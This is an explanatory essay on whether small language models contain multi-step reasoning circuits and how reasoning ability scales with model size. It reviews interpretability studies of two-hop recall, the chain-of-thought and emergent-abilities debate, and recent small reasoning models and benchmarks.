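# Multi-Step Reasoning Circuits in Small Language Models, and How Reasoning Scales with Parameter Count

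## What the question asks

Multi-step reasoning means reaching an answer through intermediate conclusions, each of which depends on the one before. A standard example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A person who answers "Austin" usually takes two steps, first recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Language model researchers call each step a hop, and they call Texas, the intermediate result that links the two hops, the bridge entity. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) gives the general form, in which one fact links a source entity to the bridge, another links the bridge to a target entity, and the question names only the source and the two relations.

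A language model can answer such a question with or without showing its steps. It may write a chain of thought, such as "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin", before it commits to an answer. Or it may output "Austin" straight away, in which case any reasoning happened inside the model and is called implicit reasoning. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines both with one formula. Given a question $x$, the model produces intermediate steps $z_1, \dots, z_M$ and then an answer $a$ that depends on $x$ and on those steps. The reasoning is explicit if the steps are written out as text and implicit if they stay inside the model. This definition assumes that the steps exist. Anyone can see them in a chain of thought, but when the model outputs only "Austin", whether it represented Texas at all is an open empirical question.

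Two linked questions follow for small models, which here means released models with roughly one to seven billion parameters. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and "7B" means seven billion of them.) Do these models contain identifiable mechanisms that carry out several reasoning steps in sequence? Does complex reasoning require some minimum size? Size affects silent and written reasoning differently because of how these models produce a single word.

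### How a transformer produces one token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the main steps. An embedding step turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A series of layers then modifies these vectors, and an unembedding step converts the last vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The vector at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state. Each layer adds to the hidden state rather than replacing it, so what an early layer adds remains available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it.

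Each layer has two parts. The attention heads move information between positions in the text. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out the operation: at position $i$, a head assigns a weight to every position up to and including $i$, multiplies each hidden state there by a learned matrix, and adds the weighted sum to the hidden state at $i$. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It consists of many neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the hidden state and, when active, adds a vector of its own. Researchers often compare this to a memory with keys and values, where the pattern is the key and the added vector is what the key retrieves. Much of a model's factual knowledge sits in the MLPs. With $h_i^{l}$ for the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$, one layer amounts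 to

$$h_i^{\text{mid}} = h_i^{l-1} + \text{Attention}^{l}(h_1^{l-1}, \dots, h_i^{l-1}), \qquad h_i^{l} = h_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^{l}(h_i^{\text{mid}}).$$

To answer the Dallas question, a model might first use MLPs in early layers to add information about Texas at the position of "Dallas". A head in a later layer could then copy that information to the end of the prompt, where MLPs in still later layers would combine "Texas" with the request for a capital and raise the score of "Austin". The lookup that turns Texas into Austin has to happen in a later layer than the one that produced Texas, so if Texas appears only in the last few layers, the layers that could have used it have already run.

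A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers, and it has the same number of sequential steps for an easy question as for a hard one. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes this in terms of width and depth. A longer prompt makes the computation wider, because the model processes more positions in parallel, but information still travels at most $L$ steps in a model with $L$ layers. The model gets more sequential steps by writing tokens. It appends each token to the text and runs all its layers again, so $T$ written tokens give $T$ passes in sequence. Once "Texas" is in the text, the next pass starts with the first hop already done.

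A written token carries far less information than a hidden state, though. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) puts a token at about 15 bits and a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at about 40,960. Fifteen bits is plenty for passing on "Texas" but may not be enough for a half-finished computation that no word expresses well. Heads in later passes can also look back at the hidden states of earlier positions, but only at those from the layer below, so a result from the top of the model can get back to the bottom only as written text.

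### Three routes to "Austin"

A correct answer does not show how the model arrived at it. To find out, researchers look for the circuit responsible, which is the subset of the model's components and the connections between them that accounts for a particular behaviour. (Complexity theorists also use "circuit" for a network of logic gates, called a "Boolean circuit" below.) At least three quite different circuits could produce "Austin".

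The model could compute the bridge and then use it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic. They identified groups of internal features that represent "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those that prepare the model to name a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features instead, the model output "Sacramento". That is hard to explain unless the answer depended on an internal representation of the state. Anthropic has not published Claude 3.5 Haiku's parameter count, so the finding shows what a two-hop circuit looks like but does not establish whether a 3B model has one.

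Alternatively, the model could recall a memorised association. Dallas, Austin and the word "capital" often appear together in text, and training may have linked them directly. Such a link is called a shortcut, because it gives the right answer without the intermediate step of identifying Texas. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked for the bridge inside Llama 3 3B, a small model from Meta, on questions that the model answered correctly. When the task was to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite showed up clearly in the middle layers. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, they could decode no trace of the director. In most individual examples, the bridge was either prominent or almost undetectable, though a bridge that this decoding method misses might still exist in some other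 form.

The last route is to add up several weak cues. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studied how models, mainly the openly released Pythia-2.8B, complete single facts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads respond to the Colosseum and raise the scores of things connected with it, including Rome and Italy. Other heads respond to "country" and raise the scores of many countries, largely regardless of the subject. Most of these contributions could not produce the answer alone, but together they give Italy the highest score. The heads that respond to the subject do so whatever the question is. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some still promote "basketball". These were one-hop facts, but the same arrangement could apply to the Dallas question, with some components promoting Texan cities and others promoting state capitals.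 Both groups would raise Austin's score, so no component would need to look up the capital of Texas.

Lindsey's team found the two-step path and a shortcut operating together on the same prompt, so whether a model reasons or memorises may have no single answer, even for one model and one prompt.

### What "capacity" can mean

When people say that small models lack the capacity to reason, "capacity" can mean several things. It most often means parameter count, because that is the number in a model's name. Parameter count measures how many learned values a model has, but not what those values do.

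A model's parameter count does not determine its depth, the number of layers. A developer can add parameters by adding layers or by widening the existing ones, but only adding layers adds many sequential stages. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) count the elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, that must happen in sequence in a single forward pass. Adding $n$ numbers in pairs takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds, so doubling the width of the hidden state adds only one round to each such sum, even though it roughly quadruples the size of the matrices involved. For Google's Gemma 3 family, their upper bounds are 4,490 sequential operations for the 1B model, 6,206 for the 4B and 11,662 for the 27B. The largest model has about 27 times the parameters of the smallest, but its upper bound is only about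 2.6 times as high. The computation a model learns to do in a pass could need far fewer steps than these bounds allow.

The number of serial steps a model can use to produce an answer depends on its depth and on how much it writes. By the same bounds, three passes through the 1B model allow up to 13,470 sequential operations, more than one pass through the 27B model. A small model allowed to write out its steps is therefore less limited in serial computation than one that must answer at once, though it may well lack other things, including the skill to write correct steps.

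Performance also depends on which facts a model knows. A model that has never learned where Dallas is will fail the two-hop question, but that failure doesn't show whether it can chain facts together. Khandelwal and Pavlick therefore measure the compositionality gap, which is the share of combined questions a model gets wrong among those for which it gets every hop right when asked separately. For Llama 3 3B, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task, so knowing both facts is evidently not enough to answer the combined question.

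The last meaning, and the easiest to overlook, is what training has taught the model. Two models with the same architecture and parameter count can differ in whether they chain facts at all. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys experiments in which transformers trained from scratch first memorise their examples and only much later acquire a circuit that combines facts. How soon they acquire it depends heavily on the training data, particularly the ratio of combined facts to single facts. In such cases, the failure to reason comes from the training data, and a larger model trained on the same data might also fail.

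Released models of different sizes usually differ in several of these respects at once. The bigger Gemma 3 models are also deeper, and bigger models generally hold more facts. Developers may also vary the training recipe with size, for instance by distilling a small model, which means training it on a stronger model's outputs. So when a 70B model outscores a 7B model from the same family, the comparison alone does not show whether the parameters, the layers, the facts or the training made the difference.

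### The strong claim and the weak claim

The claim that reasoning depends on model size has a strong and a weak form, which are easy to confuse. The strong form is that models below some number of parameters cannot do complex reasoning, however they are trained or prompted. The weak form is only that small models reason less reliably than large ones.

The strong and weak claims call for very different evidence. One small model that consistently solves a given kind of problem by reasoning refutes the strong claim for that kind of problem. The weak claim is about averages, so no number of individual successes can refute it. The strong claim should also specify whether the model may write out its steps, but it rarely does. If a problem takes more sequential steps than a model's layers can perform, the model can't solve it without writing out steps, whether it has three billion parameters or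 four hundred billion. This limit comes from the model's depth and doesn't set a special threshold for small models.

Khandelwal and Pavlick's comparison across model sizes fits the weak claim fairly well. Averaged over four tasks, the compositionality gap fell from 72% for the 1B Llama 3 model to 39% for the 405B model, and from 74% for the 1B OLMo 2 model to 49% for the 32B model. Neither series appears to show a threshold. The 1B Llama model already combined facts correctly, by whatever method, in 28% of the cases where it had all of them, and the gap did not shrink between the 70B model and the instruction-tuned 405B model.

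Both claims differ from a claim about circuits, which concerns whether a model contains a mechanism that computes a bridge and then uses it. Accuracy is the rate of correct answers over some set of questions, and it can be low even when part of that mechanism is present, or high without much multi-step reasoning. Pan and colleagues cite work on Llama 2 models that reliably recalled the bridge entity but often failed to apply it to the second hop. They also cite an experiment in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three once the researchers removed questions that a shortcut could answer. In Llama 3 3B, Khandelwal and Pavlick found only a weak correlation across tasks between how visible the bridge was and how often the model was right ($r^2 = 0.22$).

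To establish that a circuit exists, researchers have to intervene on its proposed components and check that the output changes as predicted. A high score is not enough, and a failed search does not prove that no circuit exists. Lindsey's team reports that its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and presents its cases as proofs that particular mechanisms operate in particular contexts. A similar result in a 3B model would be strong evidence against the view that small models have no multi-step mechanisms, but it would not show how often those mechanisms work.

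## Test scores by model size when the steps are written out

### The 100-billion-parameter figure

The belief that reasoning needs a very large model comes largely from one set of experiments at Google. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave language models a few solved examples followed by a new question. In one condition the examples showed only questions and answers, while in the other they also included the steps, which led the models to write out their own. The researchers changed only the prompt and did no extra training.

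They ran several model families, including GPT-3 from OpenAI and LaMDA and PaLM from Google. One of their tests was GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems that usually take several steps. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. (The GPT-3 sizes are the researchers' presumption.)

| Model | Parameters | Answer only | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 2B | 3.6 | 1.9 |
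| LaMDA | 8B | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68B | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137B | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3B | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7B | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175B | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8B | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62B | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Every model here with fewer than 10 billion parameters did worse when it wrote out its steps. The researchers concluded that chain-of-thought prompting helps only at around 100 billion parameters, and described the small models' chains as "fluent but illogical".

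Their numbers fit that figure only loosely. Writing out the steps tripled PaLM's score at 62B but added 2.5 points to LaMDA's at 68B. PaLM 62B also scored twice as high as LaMDA 137B, so something other than parameter count mattered a lot. The experiment included no PaLM model between 8B and 62B and no GPT-3 model between 6.7B and 175B, so it could not locate a threshold precisely even if there was one. Small models benefited on some easier tests, such as MultiArith, a set of simpler arithmetic word problems, where PaLM 8B's score rose from 4.2% to 15.8%.

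To find out why the smaller models failed, Wei and colleagues also read 45 of PaLM 62B's wrong solutions. They attributed 20 to misunderstanding the question and 18 to a single missing step. One problem asked how many 6-inch pieces Tracy could cut from 4 feet of wire. PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, whereas PaLM 540B converted 4 feet to 48 inches and answered 8. Weak arithmetic was another cause. When the researchers used a calculator to redo the sums in the chains of UL2, a 20B model, its score on MAWPS, another set of word problems, rose from 19.1% to 42.7%. On the harder GSM8K, it rose only from 4.4% to 6.9%.

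One of their controls tested whether the extra forward passes that a model gets by writing are enough to help. They prompted LaMDA 137B to write a row of dots before its answer instead of reasoning. It solved 6.4% of GSM8K problems, against 6.5% when it answered directly. Extra passes alone did not help, at least for a model not trained to use them, so the gain from writing out the steps came from what the model wrote.

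Wei, Tay and colleagues generalised the pattern in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and so cannot be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Performance stays near chance up to some critical size, then rises well above chance. Their examples include three-digit addition, which appeared in GPT-3 at 13B parameters, and a benefit from chain-of-thought prompting on math word problems, which they list at 68B for LaMDA. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey from December 2022, repeated the 100-billion figure and suggested that using large models might work better than training small ones for specific tasks.

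The emergent-abilities paper was more careful than many later accounts of it. Wei and colleagues wrote that the model size at which an ability appears is not fixed, and that better training data might lower it. One of their examples is a LaMDA model with only 40 million parameters, which did better at eight-digit addition when it wrote out intermediate results, after being trained on worked ones. The smallest LaMDA model that gained from chain-of-thought prompting on word problems was 1,700 times larger. Addition is a much narrower task, but the comparison suggested that a model too small to benefit from a prompt might still benefit from training.

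### How all-or-nothing scoring can create a jump

The year after, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. A test such as GSM8K gives credit only for a correct final answer. If a problem takes $k$ steps and a model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem with probability $p^k$. For ten steps:

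| Accuracy per step | Ten-step problems solved |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a model's accuracy per step rises from 50% to 70%, its final score barely changes, even though the model has become much better. A later rise from 90% to 99% per step takes the final score from 35% to 90%. Final scores alone would show a long flat stretch and then a sudden rise.

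Schaeffer and colleagues worked this out for tokens rather than reasoning steps. They assumed that a model's average error (its cross-entropy loss) falls smoothly with the number of parameters $N$, as $(N/c)^{\alpha}$, where $c$ is positive and $\alpha$ is negative. The probability of one correct token is then $\exp(-(N/c)^{\alpha})$, and the probability of getting all $L$ tokens of an answer right is approximately

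$$\text{Accuracy}(N) \approx \left[\exp\!\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right)\right]^{L}.$$

This formula changes smoothly, but for long answers its curve appears to jump. They tested the idea on GPT-3 models from 350M to 175B, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens were wrong, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Its success rate was so low that it had shown up as zero on a shorter test. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

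The same arithmetic could produce the crossover in the GSM8K table. Suppose two models each get 5% of ten-step problems right when they answer directly. If the first gets 70% of its written steps right, it solves about 3% of the problems by writing them out. If the second gets 80% right, it solves about 11%. Chain-of-thought prompting would hurt the first model and help the second, although their accuracy on each step differs by only 10 percentage points.

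This reply explains how gradual improvement can look sudden, but not why small models made so many errors per step or what would reduce them. A 3B model that gets only 70% of steps right would still be of little use on long problems, even if accuracy rises smoothly with model size. Wei and colleagues had anticipated the scoring argument in the emergent-abilities paper, and objected that it does not explain why the quality of the intermediate steps rises above chance. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

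*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) raises a different objection. It presents a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, however the answers are scored. But this is a limit on depth, and a model that writes out its steps runs its layers many times.

The independence assumption also matters more as chains get longer. Under it, a model would need 99.9% accuracy per step to solve a hundred-step problem 90% of the time, which would be very hard for a small model. A model that checks its work can recover from mistakes, so its errors don't compound in this way. Models in 2022 had little training in this.

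### What small models score now

The 100-billion-parameter threshold no longer holds on GSM8K, the test it came from. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) lists a GSM8K score of 76.0% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, before any of the paper's further training. PaLM 540B, which has 180 times the parameters, scored 56.9% in 2022. The prompts differed, and the newer model may have seen similar problems in training, but it is hard to reconcile any threshold near 100 billion with the smaller model scoring 19 points higher.

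Results on much harder tests are now similar. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) describes a 3B model from the Chinese company Sina Weibo. The paper reports scores of 94.3 on AIME26, the 2026 edition of an American mathematics competition for strong school students, and 76.4 on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table compares the model with some of the others in the paper. OJBench tests competitive programming, and GPQA-Diamond tests graduate-level science.

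| Model | Parameters | AIME26 | IMO-AnswerBench | OJBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3B | 94.3 | 76.4 | 38.6 | 70.2 |
| SmolLM3 | 3B | 41.0 | 28.7 | 5.2 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 84.0 | 48.7 | 23.5 | 76.2 |
| Olmo-3-Think | 7B | 69.1 | 49.4 | 15.6 | 46.2 |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | 14B | 73.6 | 46.2 | 14.4 | 81.9 |
| GPT-OSS (high) | 120B | 93.2 | 75.6 | 41.5 | 80.1 |
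| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671B | 94.2 | 78.3 | 48.4 | 82.4 |
| GLM-5 | 744B | 95.8 | 82.5 | 55.0 | 86.0 |

On AIME26, VibeThinker-3B scores 53 points higher than the other 3B model and ties with the 671B DeepSeek V3.2. The tie does not show that VibeThinker-3B and DeepSeek are equally good, because both are close to the maximum score. The gap between the 3B models is more informative, since parameter count cannot explain it.

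The difference probably lies in the training. Xu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a model specialised in programming, and first distilled stronger models into it. The stronger models, which the report does not name, wrote several solutions to each problem, and the researchers discarded those with wrong answers or visibly faulty steps. They trained the 3B model on all the remaining solutions, then on a harder subset containing only solutions of at least 5,000 tokens to problems that the team's earlier 1.5B model got wrong at least 75% of the time.

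Reinforcement learning came next. In this kind of training, the model attempts problems itself, an automatic checker marks the answers, and an update makes the successful attempts more likely. The method gives most weight to problems that the model solves about half the time. If $p(q)$ is the share of correct attempts on problem $q$, the weight is

$$w(q) = \exp\!\left(-\gamma\, D(p(q)\,\|\,0.5)\right),$$

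where $D$ measures how far $p(q)$ is from one half and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. A problem that the model always or never solves has little to teach it, since there is no contrast between good and bad attempts. The researchers trained in this way on mathematics, then programming, then science. They then collected good solutions from the models that each stage produced, used them to train a single model, and finished with training on following instructions.

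The model's reported AIME26 score rises to 97.1 when it uses more computation on each problem. It writes 32 solutions, picks out five key claims from each, and judges whether those claims are true. A solution's weight in the final vote is the fraction of its claims that pass, raised to the fifth power, so a single rejected claim cuts the weight to about a third. A small model evidently gains from checking its own work, though this takes far more computation than a single attempt.

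The main reason to doubt these scores is contamination, meaning that the training data may have contained test problems or close copies of them. Xu and colleagues say they removed training examples that shared runs of words with the tests, which catches copied problems but can miss reworded ones. They also tested the model on 32 programming problems from LeetCode contests held between late April and the end of May 2026, just before they published. It passed on 123 of 128 first attempts, compared with 128 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 111 for Claude Opus 4.6. Contamination is an unlikely explanation for that result, provided the team finished collecting training data before the contests.

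The developers reported both the scores and the contamination checks themselves. They have released the model, so outside groups can test it, preferably on problems written after its release.

### Does reasoning take fewer parameters than knowledge?

VibeThinker-3B is weaker on GPQA-Diamond, where it scores 70.2 against 82.4 for DeepSeek V3.2. The extra computation described above raises its score only to 72.9. Xu and colleagues propose the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis to explain the contrast. In their view, reasoning about problems with checkable answers relies on a limited set of reusable skills, such as searching for a solution, keeping track of constraints and correcting errors, and a small model can hold all of them. They propose that broad knowledge needs many parameters because each new fact takes up additional capacity.

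The idea is plausible, and the mathematics scores support part of it, but the other columns of the table fit it less well. OJBench problems have checkable answers, so if the hypothesis is right, a 3B model should score close to much larger ones. But VibeThinker-3B trails GLM-5 by 16.4 points on OJBench, slightly more than its 15.8-point gap on GPQA-Diamond. Points on the two tests are not strictly comparable, but the results do not fit a neat split in which size matters for knowledge and hardly matters for reasoning.

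GPQA-Diamond scores don't closely track parameter count either. Qwen3.5-4B beats VibeThinker-3B by 6 points with only about a billion more parameters, while Olmo-3-Think, at 7B, does much worse than both. Phi4-Reasoning-Plus, at 14B, beats the 120B GPT-OSS and nearly matches DeepSeek V3.2. Differences in training data must account for much of this. VibeThinker-3B began as a programming model, so different training data might close some of its gap in science without extra parameters.

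The tests also mix reasoning with factual knowledge, which the hypothesis treats separately. A hard science question takes reasoning as well as facts, and an Olympiad problem is much easier for someone who knows the relevant theorems. A wrong answer to either could come from a missing fact or a bad inference. In addition, reinforcement learning works most easily on problems with checkable answers, so VibeThinker-3B might be good at these problems because they suit its training, whether or not the skills involved are especially compact.

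A better test would apply one training recipe to models of several sizes and measure how quickly each kind of score rises with size. Another would supply the missing facts and check which failures remain. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) considers two competing explanations for a small model's failures. The model might not detect that its reasoning has gone wrong, or it might lack information that further reasoning cannot recover. The study uses Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B and Gemma 4 models up to 12B, with 16 attempts at each problem. It keeps only problems that a given model solves between 25% and 75% of the time, so the model can reach the answer but often does not. If missing information explained many failures on GPQA-Diamond and few in mathematics, that would be much better evidence for the hypothesis than a difference in total scores.

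### Thirteen trained numbers

Reinforcement learning can improve reasoning while changing very little of the model. Morris and colleagues froze all of the roughly 7.6 billion parameters in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained only 13 additional ones, which take up 26 bytes. The resulting model solved 91% of GSM8K problems.

The method, TinyLoRA, works by adjusting the model's existing weight matrices in a few fixed directions. For a frozen matrix $W$, the adjusted matrix is

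$$W_{\text{new}} = W + U\Sigma M V^{\top}, \qquad \text{where } M = v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \dots + v_u P_u.$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from a standard decomposition of $W$ that picks out its strongest directions, and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training changes only the numbers $v_i$. Many matrices throughout the model can share the same $v_i$, so a handful of numbers can change the behaviour of the whole network.

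Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's GSM8K score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another, where they take it from earlier work, so the gain from training 13 numbers is either about 15 points or less than 4. Harder tests leave more room for improvement. On MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, training 13 numbers raised the score from 64.6% to 74.6%, and training all the parameters raised it only to 78.2%. Across six mathematics tests, training 13 numbers raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, an increase about two thirds as large as the one from full training.

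A course in mathematics would not fit in 26 bytes, so most of the skill must already have been in the model. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model had the necessary knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, perhaps by making its solutions longer. When they trained the same 13 numbers to imitate written solutions instead of using reinforcement learning, the score reached only 83%. Their explanation is that imitation requires the model to absorb more, because it is trained to reproduce every detail of a solution, relevant or not, while reinforcement learning uses only whether the answer was right.

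The researchers generally had to train more numbers in smaller models. On the same six tests, training 16 numbers gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct less than a third of the gain from full training, and reaching about 80% took 252. Llama 3 models barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers and generally needed about ten times as many as Qwen models. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's original training may have included similar problems. If so, some of the improvement from training the 13 numbers could come from familiarity with this type of problem. All the tests were in mathematics, so the result may not apply to other kinds of reasoning.

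### Holding a skill and discovering it

A small model may be able to store a skill that it would never have found by itself. A student can follow and reuse a proof that took a mathematician years to discover, and a 3B model might do the same with a stronger model's solutions. Arguments about minimum size often fail to distinguish whether a few billion parameters can store a reasoning procedure from whether a small model would learn that procedure without a stronger model's solutions.

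If VibeThinker-3B's scores hold up, a 3B model can carry out the long chains of reasoning that competition mathematics demands. That would refute the strong claim for problems of that kind when the model may write out its steps. But VibeThinker-3B learned from stronger models before training on its own attempts, so its scores do not show that 3B models can discover such reasoning methods unaided.

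*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that distillation from a strong teacher can work poorly for small models. The study covers student models from 0.5B to 32B in the Qwen2.5 family and from 1B to 70B in the Llama 3 family. It compares a teacher that writes long chains of thought, QwQ-32B-Preview, with one that writes shorter ones, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and large teachers with small ones, such as the 72B and 3B versions of Qwen2.5. The finding suggests that the model that solves problems best is not always the best teacher, and that a correct solution can still be poor training material for a small model.

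That result seems to conflict with VibeThinker-3B's, which learned from strong teachers and very long solutions. The two may be compatible, because Xu and colleagues also filtered the solutions heavily, moved from a broad mixture to harder problems, and followed imitation with reinforcement learning. When they later trained the model on solutions from its own earlier stages, they scored each solution by how unlikely it was under the current model. They favoured middle-to-high scores and dropped the extremes, so the material was new to the model but not too unfamiliar. We can't tell which of these steps made the difference without a version of VibeThinker-3B that skips some of them.

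In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct improved from 32.7% to 48.0% on the six mathematics tests when this training could change all its parameters, with no teacher's solutions at that stage. But it started with considerable ability, and the 13-number result suggests that this kind of training can get a long way by making better use of skills a model already has. Researchers who train tiny models from scratch on reasoning traces have more control over what a model has learned at the start, though on simpler tasks.

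If a small model learned to solve problems it had failed in many earlier attempts and never solved, without seeing anyone else's solutions, that would be clearer evidence of discovery. VibeThinker-3B's training was not set up to test for this, because Xu and colleagues removed the problems the model never solved, along with those it always solved, before each stage of reinforcement learning.

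## Test scores by model size when only the answer is given

Small models that score high in mathematics do so by writing out their reasoning. Most tests that require an answer without written reasoning use two-hop questions about facts.

### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues introduced the standard measure in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022). They gave GPT-3 models of several sizes two-hop questions, many of them about celebrities, and also asked about each hop separately. As a formula, the compositionality gap is

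$$\text{gap} = 1 - \frac{\text{questions with both hops and the combination right}}{\text{questions with both hops right}}.$$

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 chains of facts, such as Mona Lisa to Leonardo to Italy. For each chain, it worded the question combining its steps in more than one way.

| Model | First hop right | Second hop right | Combined, wording 1 | Combined, wording 2 |
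|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 | 20 | 12 | 14 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19 | 20 | 12 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20 | 20 | 11 | 11 |

Qwen3-1.7B recalled both facts in all 20 chains but combined them in only 12, so its gap is 8/20, or 40%. With the other wording, its gap is 6/20, or 30%. Gemma-3-1B's gap is 45% with either wording. These differences mean little with so few chains, but all three models clearly failed to combine facts they could recall. They typically gave the bridge as the answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

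Press and colleagues found that the gap did not shrink as the GPT-3 models got bigger, and *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) still cited this as the general pattern two years later. A larger model can therefore score higher without reasoning better. Suppose a small model knows both facts behind 300 of 1,000 questions and answers 150 of them correctly, while a large model knows both facts behind 800 and answers 400 of them correctly. The large model scores 40% and the small one 15%, but both have a gap of 50%, so the whole improvement comes from knowing more facts.

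Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the gap does shrink with size in the newer Llama 3 family. Press and colleagues used full questions, whereas Khandelwal and Pavlick mostly gave ten example pairs, such as a song title and a year, and left the model to infer that the year was the artist's year of birth. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added a short instruction stating the task, the gap shrank even faster with size, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to closing it. Unclear prompts therefore don't seem to explain why the small models did worse.

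A larger model may also have memorised more shortcuts, though, and each one that works makes its gap look smaller.

### A test without shortcuts

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, measured how common such shortcuts could be. They searched Dolma, a large public collection of training text, for the subject and answer of each of the 8,693 questions in Press and colleagues' celebrity dataset. The two appeared together in at least one document for 85% of all the questions, and for 100% of those about the capital of a celebrity's country.

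They then built a dataset called SOCRATES, short for "shortcut-free latent reasoning". They started with fact pairs from Wikidata, a public database, and chose kinds of question in which the subject and the answer have no obvious direct link. They also removed subjects whose names reveal the bridge, such as the University of Washington, which anyone could guess is in the United States. To find these cases, they asked two language models to guess the country from the name alone and dropped every item that either model got right. About 100,000 questions remained.

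Yang and colleagues next discarded any question whose subject and answer appear in the same document, under any of their names. Developers rarely publish their training data, so the researchers used six public collections, with about 4.8 billion distinct documents, as a stand-in. The filter removed most of the questions, leaving about 32,000. The researchers cut these to 7,232 by thinning out the most common type and removing faulty items.

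Some lucky guesses vary by model, so the researchers removed further questions separately for each model. One question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year Turid Balke was born. She was born in 1921, and the answer is Albert Einstein. One model also answered "Einstein" when the researchers deleted her name from the question, so they did not count its correct answer. They also excluded cases in which a model wrote the bridge before its answer or listed several candidates.

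What remains is a score that they call latent composability, the share of combined questions a model gets right among those where it knows both facts. Apart from the exclusions, it is 100% minus the compositionality gap. They tested 41 models from nine families, with open models ranging from 2B to 123B parameters. The two best were closed models:

| Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
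| All | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Bridge is a country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Bridge is a year | 6.7% | 5.7% |

The overall scores are low mainly because of the mix of questions. By the paper's counts, 6,975 of the 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge and only 166 have a country. The document filter caused much of this imbalance, because the subjects and answers of country questions often appear together. A dataset of mostly country questions would have given the same models scores near 80%.

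In one country question, a model had to name the national anthem of the country where the Royal University of Law and Economics is based. It correctly answered "Nokor Reach", the anthem of Cambodia. In one year question, a model had to name the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Nyenrode Business University was founded. It wrongly answered "Albert Camus", although it had learned that the university was founded in 1946 and that Hermann Hesse won that year.

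Yang and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that models do well on country questions because ordinary text often combines facts about countries, which would train a model to combine them too. To check whether the filter had missed some shortcuts, they also excluded country questions whose subject and answer appear together on any page that Google Search found. For the five models with enough questions left, scores fell by an average of only about 3% of their original value. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also describes two-hop failures as unstable across domains, so a single average over mixed questions may give little information about a model.

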